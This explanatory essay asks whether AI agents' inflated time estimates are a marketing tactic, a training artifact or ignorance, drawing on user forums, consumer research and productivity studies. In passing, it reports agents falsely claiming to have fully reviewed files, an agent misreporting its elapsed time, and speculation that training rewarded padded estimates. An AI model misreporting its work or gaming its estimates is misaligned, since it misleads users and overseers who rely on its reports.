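# Do marketing incentives shape what AI models say about their own effort and speed?

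## What is the claim that AI models underpromise to impress?

AI models that can carry out a whole job, such as building a piece of software, often estimate beforehand how long it will take. Users have noticed that these estimates tend to be far too long, with models predicting days or weeks for work they then finish in minutes or hours. Some users suspect that AI companies have built models to follow the old advice to salespeople and contractors, "underpromise and overdeliver", so that customers are impressed by the product's speed.

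A customer of Replit, a company whose AI builds apps from a written description, started a thread on its user forum titled *Clever tactic to make us feel Replit is cheap*. Replit's AI had given the customer a plan for a new app. It divided the work into ten phases, from setting up the database (3 to 4 days) to testing and launch (5 to 7 days), and estimated a total of about 35 to 50 working days, or 7 to 10 weeks. The customer assumed the AI would need far less time, and read the plan as a price comparison that made Replit look like a bargain next to a hired developer, who would take that long and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

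One self-described victim had apparently calculated the cost of a freelancer at $30 an hour for 45 hours a week, which would come to $13,500 for ten weeks. Another user built a business app in under 2 hours after the AI estimated 120. A third objected that the comparison was out of date because human developers now use AI too and work perhaps 30% faster. A fourth complained that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, estimated a week for jobs that took about 15 minutes.

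The thread is weak evidence. The first poster never mentions how long the app took, and the 120-hour figure comes from one user's memory. But users of other products report similar overestimates. The blogger subaud (2026) complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, estimates 30 minutes for a 90-second task. In a second Replit thread, *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a user remembers ChatGPT giving laughable estimates in days. If models from several companies do this, a trick specific to Replit cannot be the whole explanation, though the companies could share a motive.

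### Two forms of the argument, and two rivals

The word "tactic" implies that somebody chose it. In this form of the argument, people at a company decide that long time estimates are good for business, and they train or instruct its model to give them.

In the other form of the claim, a model picks up the habit of overestimating how long work will take without anyone deciding that it should, because training happens to reward it for finishing under its estimate. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, made a similar guess, that models may have been rewarded for beating their own estimates of implementation time, or may have learned a similar habit elsewhere in training that carried over. For that to work, training would have to score the model against its own estimate.

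If a company deliberately trains its model to give long time estimates, it is managing its customers' impressions, and the charge of marketing fits. But a model could also learn to pad its estimates because padding scored well in training, and its makers may not understand why it does so. Even then, commercial incentives could have an indirect effect if the scores came from users who liked getting results sooner than promised.

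Both forms of the claim are users' suspicions. Neither the Replit poster nor the Hacker News commenter offers a document, a leak or a measurement, and the commenter's version begins with "maybe". The Replit poster does show that a long estimate can be useful to the seller. That gives the company a motive, but it doesn't show that the company caused the estimate. Writers who have examined the question in more depth tend to explain long estimates without any motive. The essay *Coding agents sense of time*, for example, names two causes, human-written training text and the lack of a clock.

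They point to two rival explanations:

- The model does not know its own speed, and repeats the durations that people have written down for people's work.
- The model pads out of ordinary caution, much as human engineers do with the rule of thumb that Goedecke (2026), in *How I estimate work as a staff software engineer*, calls ridiculous: double the first guess and add 20%.

From here on, padding means giving an estimate longer than one's own median expectation, for whatever reason. A cautious model therefore pads, while an ignorant model, whose long estimate is its best guess, does not. The commercial argument usually assumes padding too, although a company could in principle get the same effect by training a model to really be ignorant of how long its work takes. So one difference between these accounts is whether the model has a better estimate than the one it gives.

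Long time estimates can also lose a seller business, so deliberately tuning models to give them is less clearly profitable than the Replit thread suggests. *Coding agents sense of time* describes agents that finish one phase in four minutes and then stop to ask permission for the next, because they estimate it will take one or two weeks. Others choose a quick patch over a proper repair because they overestimate the repair time in the same way. A customer who believes such an estimate may never order the work, and so never sees it finished early. The tactic works only on customers who go ahead anyway or who, like the Replit poster, recognize that the estimate is inflated but still think the comparison makes the agent look good.

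### Where a model's estimate can come from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. It picks up facts and styles, and also how long work takes people, from sources such as blog posts about features that took two weeks, project plans, and estimates exported from task-tracking software. *Coding agents sense of time* compares the result to a price in the wrong currency. The model learned how many weeks a feature takes a person, and it gives that figure for its own work without converting it.

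In the second stage, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and the outcome is scored by a person, another model, or a program that checks whether the code runs. Training uses this score, called the reward, to make whatever the model did before a high score more likely. That includes behaviour that nobody had in mind when they designed the scoring, so the accidental form of the argument is at least possible.

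Users usually work with more than the bare model. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. It might open a file, change it, run the tests, read the result and decide what to do next. The software around the model that lets it work this way is called the harness. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. The harness affects how much a model does before it stops. *Your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong about experiments with both, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. To forecast its own working time, a model would need information about the harness as well as about itself.

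Finally, a developer could ask for generous estimates, or for none, in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the user's message. Users can often add standing instructions of their own. In *Implementation timeline accuracy*, one participant recommends using replit.md, a file of such instructions, to tell the agent not to estimate time frames.

A company that wanted its model to quote long times could practically do so in two ways. It could write the instruction into the system prompt, which takes little effort but which outsiders may one day get to read. Or it could reward long quotes in training, which takes more work and leaves less for outsiders to see. When a firm builds its agent on another company's model, the firm writes the system prompt, while the model's maker controls the training. The Replit user who blamed Claude was in effect accusing a different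 company from the one named in the thread's title.

### Three weeks of whose time?

"Three weeks" can mean three weeks of a person's labour or three weeks of wall-clock time, the time between the start of the job and the end. The two resemble each other for a human developer, but they can differ by a factor of hundreds for an agent, and models' estimates often aren't labelled as one or the other.

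The Replit plan looks like an estimate of human labour, because it counts in working days and assumes a five-day week. The figure of 35 to 50 days might even be fair for one developer, though nobody in the thread checked. The mistake would then be that the plan didn't say the estimate was for a human. In *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a user told an agent that it was an AI developer and should give a more accurate assessment. The agent replied that it had been estimating for a human developer, then gave a new estimate in minutes and finished in half that time.

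The second quote is hard to explain as only a mix-up over units, because the agent now knew whose time the user meant and still overestimated by a factor of two, though its original plans were out by far more. *Your agents are not time aware* reports similar results from experiments that asked models how long the same tasks would take "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. The models' estimates for the human were three to four times longer than those for themselves. In an extreme case, rewriting the programming tool LuaJIT from scratch, Anthropic's Fable 5 predicted 480 minutes (8 hours) for itself and 240,000 minutes (4,000 hours) for a person. The models therefore distinguished their own time from a person's when the question specified which was meant, but their forecasts for themselves were still too long, typically by a factor of between three and ten on the jobs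 they completed well.

A complaint about a model's estimate is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the model was asked. An agent that volunteers "7 to 10 weeks" in a planning document may be describing how long a human team would take. But if a user asks the agent how long it will take to do the task itself and it answers "90 minutes", it has made a prediction about its own speed, which the user can check by timing the work.

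### Four kinds of effort claim

An effort claim is any statement a model makes about the time or work a task will take, is taking or has taken, so the term covers more than advance estimates. There are four kinds of effort claim, and the suspicion about underpromising applies to them differently.

Strictly speaking, only a forecast can be an underpromise, because it is made before the work starts. The 120 hours in the Replit thread was a forecast, or at least the user took it for one.

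*Why can't agents tell the time?* (Cockayne, 2026) describes an agent that had 90 minutes for some exploratory programming and reported after about four minutes that it had used about 50. Cockayne doubts that it was lying, and suspects that it had never checked a clock and had added up its own estimates for each step. The error is odd for a product tuned to look fast, since it hides the speed that is supposed to impress the customer. If someone replies that 50 minutes makes the work look more thorough, then both long and short times count as flattery, and no reported time could disprove the argument. Anyone who makes it should say beforehand whether they expect the reported times to be too long or too short.

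Agents' reports after a task cover how long it took and what they did. The account of what they did can be false even if it says nothing about time. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their session logs and found agents claiming complete reviews of files when they had not read them all. Such a false report makes the product look good more directly than a forecast that a task will take a long time, because it credits the agent with work it did not do. But exaggerating completed work is a different failing from making biased time forecasts, and an agent can do either without the other.

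The last kind of claim is about human time saved, or how long a person would have needed for what the AI has just done. Companies openly use models' estimates for this. In Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, Claude estimates how long people would need for the tasks they bring to it. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* does something similar for Devin, the company's programming agent, with rules that keep the estimate low. The estimator follows the path a person would have taken, ignores the agent's detours and retries, and excludes parts of the problem that the user had already worked out. These precautions are sensible, but the seller is still assessing its own product, and a higher estimate of human time makes that product look better.

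The method also has uses outside sales. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used it in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A model estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates implied time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times, a range wide enough to support very different advertising claims.

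The Replit plan fits two of these kinds, which is much of why it annoyed the customer. It looked like a forecast of the agent's own time, which the customer thought absurd. If it was read as an estimate of human labour, and compared with the hours the agent could build the app in, it implied a claim of human time saved, though the customer had to calculate the saving.

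## Do people reward work that beats its estimate?

The advice to underpromise assumes that customers like a result more when it beats the forecast. Expectation disconfirmation, a theory in consumer research that goes back to work by Richard Oliver in 1980, similarly holds that satisfaction depends on the gap between what customers expected and what they got. If two plumbers each take an hour, the one who quoted two hours should leave a happier customer than the one who quoted thirty minutes.

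Disappointment does seem to lower satisfaction. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) reports that people became less satisfied when they learned that their devices handled data in ways they had not expected, based on a field study of 35 people and an experiment on 132. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) ran two experiments in which people did real work, and found that participants mistook their elation or disappointment for a quality of the task. Similarly, a user who is surprised by a fast finish might conclude that the agent is good just because it finished earlier than expected.

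The effect looks small in ordinary chatbot use, though. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found a correlation of about 0.17 between how often answers exceeded a user's expectations and how satisfied the user was with the whole session. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

### Low expectations can stick

Lowering customers' expectations can also lower their opinion of what they get. Suppose satisfaction equals Q + b(Q − E), where E is what the customer expected, Q is how good the result seems, and b is how much the gap matters. If Q never changed, lowering E would always raise satisfaction. But if Q falls by a fraction a of any cut in E, then cutting E by one point changes satisfaction by b(1 − a) − a. With b at 0.5, the cut raises satisfaction if a is 0.2 and lowers it if a is 0.4.

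In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues found that people thought less of AI models that had been undersold to them than of models that had been oversold, even after using them. The 162 participants each read a page introducing a model, then used one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. For a third of them the page was accurate, for a third it described a better model than the one they would use, and for the rest it described a worse one. Before starting the tasks, people who expected the worse model rated its intelligence at 4.79 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.46 among those who expected the better one. Using the models narrowed this gap but did not close it, even though the experiment's design gave the undersold group better models on average.

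Impressions improved most among people who felt the model had beaten their expectations. The quality of the finished work did not predict how impressions changed.

Underselling speed with a long time estimate may work better than underselling general ability, because users can more easily check how long a task took than judge how intelligent an agent is. A low expectation about speed should therefore be less likely to last. The experiment can't settle this because its introductory page showed each model's speed score alongside scores for reasoning and creativity.

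### Promises kept and promises exceeded

Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley tested the old advice more directly in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014), using imagined, remembered and real promises. In the imagined case, which Epley described to Government Executive (2014), a friend promises feedback on a paper, then gives less than promised, exactly what was promised, or exceptionally good comments. People rated the friend lower for giving less, but were no more positive about exceptional comments than about a kept promise. The results for remembered promises were much the same.

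In the test of real promises, 60 undergraduates could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works. They didn't have time for all 40, so each had a partner who promised to solve 10. The researchers secretly told some partners to solve 5, some 10 and some 15. Students were less happy when a partner fell short, but 15 puzzles made them no happier than 10, even though they earned more. They also rated their partner's effort, on a scale from 1 to 11, no higher for 15 puzzles than for 10.

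Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts how people rated promises on a happiness scale from −5 to 5. At the time, they rated a broken promise about −3, a kept promise 4 and an exceeded one 3. Looking back later, they gave ratings of about −2, 3 and 3.5. Gneezy and Epley's explanation, in the abstract that CME Outfitters reprints, is that people overvalue kept promises and do not seem to undervalue exceeded ones.

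These results count against padding estimates to impress people, but they support padding to avoid being late. If the chart's first set of figures is accurate, an agent that always quotes its median time would finish late half the time and early the other half, for an average happiness of about 0. An agent that padded enough to be early every time would score 3, and more padding would gain it nothing. On this evidence, a seller should add only enough margin to cover most delays, which would not produce a forecast of weeks for an afternoon's work.

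This finding may not apply well to AI agents, for two reasons. Gneezy and Epley's real partners did only 50% more puzzles than they promised, whereas some agents finish in a hundredth of the time they quoted. A time estimate also may not be a promise. Gneezy told Time that people treat promises as social contracts, and that "promises are not merely expectations". In another of his experiments, people were happier when a result surpassed their expectations than when it only met them. So the case for underpromising is stronger if users take an agent's "two weeks" as a guess than if they take it as a commitment.

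### The price of a long quote

All of these experiments start after the customer has agreed to the deal. In a shop, a long quote can lose the sale first.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Sooner or Later?*, measured how promised delivery times affect sales at Collage.com, an online retailer. They changed the delivery times shown to shoppers without changing the actual delivery speed, then compared how sales changed in places with and without the new estimates. The data covered 212,340 transactions in 7,090 cities. Promising delivery one day sooner raised sales by 0.73% and profits by 2.0%. Promising it one day later lowered both by similar amounts.

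Those are modest losses, and a retailer might accept them in return for happier customers. Cui and colleagues also found that aggressive promises led to more returned products and fewer customers coming back. That is a good argument against promising too little time, but it doesn't show that promising too much wins extra loyalty.

Larger exaggerations in an estimate can presumably drive away more customers. Emory University's *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* describes a period when Amazon quoted delivery times of a month and shoppers turned to competitors such as Walmart. Cui, who was then at Emory, suggests Amazon might have been able to deliver sooner but "chose to promise customers one month".

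The retail evidence suggests that customers who believe a long estimate may never order the work. Those who don't believe it, like the Replit customer with the ten-week plan, won't be surprised when the work finishes early. An AI company that advertises speed has another reason to worry about long estimates, because they contradict its advertising.

### How airlines pad

Airlines show that a whole industry will inflate its time estimates when it has a reason to. Since 1987 the US Department of Transportation has required large domestic airlines to report how punctual their flights are, and the figures are used in widely read rankings. Because airlines set their own schedules, an airline can improve its ranking by flying faster or by scheduling more time for the same flight, a practice known as schedule padding. *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?* (Forbes, Yuan and Lederman, 2018) used the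 reported data to document the growth of padding.

*Airline Schedule Padding Isn’t Cheating*, a post on the airline blog Cranky Flier, cites an analysis in which scheduled flight times had risen by an average of 8 minutes since 1996, and by 27 minutes for departures from New York's JFK airport. According to press reporting quoted by Live and Let's Fly, Southwest's scheduled time from Phoenix to Las Vegas rose from 60 minutes to 80, and American's from Chicago to Newark rose from two hours to two and a half.

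Some of that increase is honest, because congested airports make flights longer and a schedule that allows for this is more accurate. Cranky Flier argues that airlines are balancing efficient operations against customer satisfaction, and that nobody is cheating. Flights that arrive on schedule are also easier to plan around.

The form of the ranking also affects which cases firms work on. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2010) point out in *Do Firms Game Quality Ratings?* that many ratings only record whether a product passes a threshold, which gives firms an incentive to work on the cases they can most easily get past it. For example, an airline has reason to add a few minutes to the scheduled time of a flight that would otherwise be slightly late.

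Two differences weaken the comparison between AI agents and airlines. Airlines pad their schedules to improve a published punctuality score, and AI companies have no equivalent score. Airlines also pad by much less. Scheduled times on the two routes above grew by a quarter to a third, in an industry with an obvious motive and decades of practice, while models' forecasts for their own work are typically several times too long. It would be odd for someone at an AI company to deliberately pad estimates by so much more than airlines do.

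### Work that people can see

Research also suggests that customers don't always want the quickest service. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built imitation travel websites and had people search for flights. Some of the 266 participants in their first experiment got results instantly. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or a display that also listed the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights. People who saw the list rated the service's value 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Buell and Norton conclude that the appearance of work makes a service seem more valuable, an effect they call the labor illusion.

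In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. Seeing the work made people more willing to wait, but the wait itself did not help, and in the first experiment ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

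This matters for padding because an agent that beats its estimate by a wide margin can look as if it hardly tried. A customer who expects an app to take ten weeks and gets it in two hours may be delighted, or may suspect that the agent left something out.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues at New York University studied something similar with a chatbot. They asked 240 people to do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each person's chatbot paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before answering, then produced text at the same speed for everyone. After all three tasks, participants rated the answers from 1 to 7.

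| Delay before the answer | Average rating for thoughtfulness | Share who noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | about 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | about 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | about 82% |

People also found answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), though 20 seconds brought no clear gain. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* asks whether companies should use timing to shape users' impressions and, if they do, whether they should tell users.

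The differences are small, and the delay had no detectable effect on trust or on whether the answers met people's expectations. The result on expectations matters most here because underpromising is supposed to work by meeting or beating them. But nobody told the participants how long they would wait, so there was no estimate to beat.

A larger study outside the laboratory suggests that users care more about seeing an answer being written than about how long it takes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. From March 2026 the site sometimes saved money by replaying a stored answer, which typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, whereas a fresh one was written out on the screen over about 4.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had won or lost votes in both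 forms. The same texts won 57% of their votes when visitors watched them being written and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant versions superficial or incorrect.

Part of this penalty for instant answers may come from the contrast with a rival answer still being written beside them, because the penalty was smaller when both answers were instant. When visitors watched answers being written, they did not detectably favor slower ones. Doubling the wait cut the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%.

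A company that wanted to exploit the labor illusion would therefore do better to show its agent opening files and running tests than to inflate the estimate. Many agents already show these steps, for reasons that may have nothing to do with marketing.

### Who would be impressed?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied an AI's time estimate for a job and then measured how satisfied people were. Tan and Nov (2026) ran a related experiment, *Counting the Wait*, in which they interrupted 425 people during a set of visual puzzles and made them wait 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some people saw a countdown of the time remaining, some saw the time elapsed, and some saw no clock. The countdown frustrated people more than the elapsed time did, but the wait felt longer with no clock than with the countdown. So showing people the time remaining can itself annoy them. But the countdown came from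 the experimenters' software, and it did not overstate the wait so that people would finish early.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could give everyone the same agent and job, have the agent quote ten minutes to some people and two weeks to others, and record who goes ahead and how they rate the result. Until someone does this, the case for padding estimates depends on the circumstances in which people see them.

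Padding an estimate is safest when the user is already committed. If an agent gives an estimate and starts work at once, it can't lose the job by giving a long one, and a subscriber has already paid. If the agent stops to ask permission, as some coding agents do between phases, the user can still say no.

The user also has to see the estimate and remember it long enough to notice that the agent beat it. Nearly a fifth of the people in the New York University study did not report a delay even at 20 seconds, and Gneezy and Epley's students gave no credit for five extra puzzles. Users may likewise overlook an agent that quotes 20 minutes and takes 15. They would almost certainly notice one that quotes two weeks and takes an hour, but they would then find it hard to believe a similar estimate the next time.

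The effect then fades with experience. In a supplement to their delivery paper, Cui and colleagues model the arrival time a customer expects as the promised time plus an adjustment based on the retailer's record. If orders usually come early, the customer expects them early. Users of coding agents can make the same adjustment. If an agent has forecast a week for each of ten tasks and finished each in a few minutes, the user will take an eleventh forecast of a week to mean a few minutes and will not be impressed when the task takes that long.

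Padding should work best on a fairly narrow group of people who are new to a product but have already signed up and set the agent to work, such as those in the first days of a subscription. Regular users are committed but have learned to discount the estimates, while prospective customers may believe them and walk away.

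## Which claims about effort and speed do AI companies profit from?

AI companies profit from several kinds of claims about time, some of which favor short times and others long ones. A company that charges extra for a fast mode wants customers to care about short waits. When it announces that a model worked alone for a week, the long duration is the selling point. When it advertises human time saved, it benefits from a high estimate of how long people would have needed. An agent that forecasts two weeks for work it finishes in an afternoon supports none of these claims, unless the customer takes the forecast as an estimate of human time.

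### Speed and stamina

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Tokens are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model reads as input and writes as output. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can also buy a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. For a job that normally produces a million output tokens in 100 minutes, fast mode would raise the output cost from $40 to $80 and save up to an hour.

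Customers who pay for the fast mode of Anthropic's Opus models get only a shorter wait. In its documentation, Anthropic promises identical quality and suggests turning the mode off when cost matters more than speed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that fast mode for Opus 4.6 cost up to six times the standard rate, so Anthropic apparently expected some customers to value speed highly.

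OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a similar offer of up to twice the speed for twice the price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also advertises the speed of the standard version. In simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75. OpenAI also says Astra can do many time-consuming chores "faster than you can", based on times from its own demonstration runs.

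A two-week forecast might push an impatient customer towards fast mode, though that would only cut the forecast to five or six days. If the customer paid double and then learned that standard mode would have finished in twenty minutes, they would have good reason to feel cheated.

Companies also promote their models' ability to work for a long time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said they could work autonomously for longer than any previous Claude model. It gave the example of a genomics project in which Mythos 5, in "over a week of largely autonomous work", assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model on them. Anthropic now advertises that Fable 5.2 can run engineering projects for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents.

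A week of work is impressive if earlier models failed sooner, but a long run can reflect slowness as well as persistence. A model that ran at half the speed would spend two weeks on the same genomics project and appear to have twice the stamina. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimating the length at which a model fails in half of its attempts.

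Even that measure depends heavily on who picks the tasks. In a January update on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) cites METR's result of about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's own usage data gave about 3.5 hours for work through its API, which businesses' software uses, and about 19 hours for its chat site. Anthropic attributes the longer times to users breaking big jobs into steps, correcting the model as it goes, and choosing tasks they expect it to succeed at. In Anthropic's data, Claude itself estimated the human hours and judged which tasks had succeeded.

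A company that advertises its agent's stamina has some reason to like long forecasts, because an agent that says a job will take three days sounds ambitious. That effect is lost if the agent finishes in twenty minutes.

### How Claude's estimates become a published figure

At the June launch, Anthropic passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. The two-month figure is an estimate, because nobody did the job by hand.

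Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) makes this kind of comparison on a large scale, using 100,000 conversations from its chat site. The method has five steps:

1. Claude reads a conversation and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need for the same tasks, assuming that the person has the right skills, background information and tools.
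2. Claude estimates how many minutes the user spent, including time for typing, reading, thinking and checking the answers.
3. The researchers match the conversations to O*NET, a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and take the median estimates for each task.
4. They divide the time with Claude by the time without it, and subtract the result from 1 to get the share of time saved.
5. To estimate the effect on the US economy, they weight each task by how much of an occupation's time it takes up and by the occupation's share of total wages.

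Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average and that using Claude cut that time by about 80%. In one extreme case, users finished curriculum work in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours. Anthropic calculated that if the whole US economy adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year.

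Claude estimated both times being compared. Nobody timed the users, and no professional did the same tasks without AI. Claude also had no record of what happened after a conversation ended, such as an hour spent fixing its answer. Anthropic acknowledges this and warns that its figures might overstate the gains. It also notes that randomized trials of AI tools have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some found a loss of time.

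### What doubling the estimate does

In its full January report, Anthropic (2026) estimates that the average task on the chat site takes 3.1 hours without AI and about 15 minutes with it, a speedup of 12.4 times. If Claude had doubled its estimate of the human time to 6.2 hours, the calculated speedup would have doubled to 24.8 times without anyone working faster.

The share of time saved would rise only from 92% to 96%. An inflated estimate of human time therefore does little for a company that advertises percentages, but fully benefits one that advertises multiples. Anthropic has used both: its 2025 study led with the 80% figure, and the January update reported that Claude sped up tasks by a factor of 9 when the prompt took a high-school education to understand and 12 when it took a college degree.

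The effect on the economic forecast falls in between, because the forecast uses the logarithm of the speedup. If every task took 80% less time, the speedup would be 5 and its natural logarithm 1.61. Doubling the estimates of how long humans take would increase the speedup to 10 and the logarithm to 2.30, raising the forecast by about 43%.

### Whether anyone would notice

Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of human time in two ways. It reworded the question for 1,800 conversations, and the answers barely changed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. It then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real programming tasks and compared its estimates with the hours that developers had logged. The rank correlation with the logged times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. On logarithmic scales, which take account of how much longer one task is than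 another, the developers did clearly better, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with Claude's 0.46. The developers also knew the code, which Claude had not seen.

These correlations show that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones moderately well, but not whether its estimates are too long overall. If Claude tripled every estimate, both correlations would stay the same, but the advertised speedup would triple. Anthropic does report that Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall.

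Epoch AI, a research group, found the same weakness when it had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Their estimates agreed almost perfectly on which changes were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A company could therefore report a tenfold speedup instead of a fourfold one by choosing a different model as judge, and the correlations wouldn't reveal the difference.

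Anthropic's January update cut its productivity forecast to account for tasks that Claude had failed. The extra growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 using data from the chat site, and to 1.0 using data from the API. Anthropic's choice to publish these lower figures is evidence that it doesn't simply want the biggest number.

### A check from outside the industry

METR's transcript study found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times among seven METR staff. It used the same ratio as Anthropic, but with a better estimate of the denominator, the time spent with AI. METR estimated this from the transcripts' timestamps by counting every ten-minute window in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was running several agents.

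GPT-5 estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, with instructions to give no credit for failed work, abandoned work, or time spent setting up the agent. METR compared its answers with 34 human estimates. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were longer. GPT-5 is an OpenAI model and the staff were using an Anthropic product, so bias toward its own developer's product can't explain the longer estimates.

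METR calls its result a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, for several reasons:

- People use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of 8 sampled changes without it, and those made up about 47% of the estimated human time.
- The staff specialize in their tasks, so they would probably have finished faster than the "experienced software engineer" whom GPT-5 had in mind.
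- Claude Code covers only part of a working day. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours is 2.5 times as productive overall.

The person with the highest savings also ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Part of the figure of 13 may therefore come from jobs done in parallel, and METR couldn't tell how valuable the extra jobs were.

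### Users overestimate the savings too

People tend to overestimate how much time AI saves, even without seeing a company's estimate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one group predict how long short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist or adding 27 and 56, would take with and without a chatbot, then timed other people doing them. The first group expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was not reliably different from zero.

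They predicted that working alone would take 99 seconds, close to the actual 93.7, but they expected to take 43.3 seconds with the chatbot and took 86.2. Much of the extra time went into writing prompts. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working without it.

Practice didn't correct this within a session. People who had to use AI on two tasks were more likely to choose it for later ones (44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7%) and to think it was faster. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion experiment by the same team, found that AI reduced how much effort people felt they were making, even where it saved no time, so they may have mistaken an easier task for a quicker one. It also found a real saving of about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. All of these tasks were tiny by the standards of a coding agent.

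Professionals have made the same mistake on longer work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed AI on about half of them. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

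That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. METR (2026) repeated it from August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but the margins of error on both results included no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

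METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group.

The table converts all of these results to speedups, where 1 means no change and anything below 1 means AI slowed people down.

| Study | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup |
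|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, conversations | Claude's estimate | Claude's estimate | about 5 |
| METR, transcripts | GPT-5's estimate | timestamps | about 1.5 to 13 |
| METR, survey | respondents' opinion | respondents' opinion | 3 |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | programmers' logs | programmers' logs | 0.84 |
| METR, late 2025 | programmers' logs | programmers' logs | 1.2 and 1.04 |

The speedups are larger in studies where somebody estimated how long the work would take without AI than in those where programmers logged that time. Part of the gap reflects differences in the tools and tasks studied, and the last trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. But sellers who want impressive figures have a reason to prefer estimates, and customers who already expect large savings are unlikely to question them.

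### Paying for effort

Many customers pay according to how much work a model does. Each token has a price, so an answer costs more when the model reasons for longer first. Developers can often choose an effort setting, and higher settings generally make a model write more tokens. In 2025, Replit introduced what it calls effort-based pricing, which charges more for requests that take its agent more work.

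Token use varies a great deal between jobs. In its June report on Claude's use at work, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

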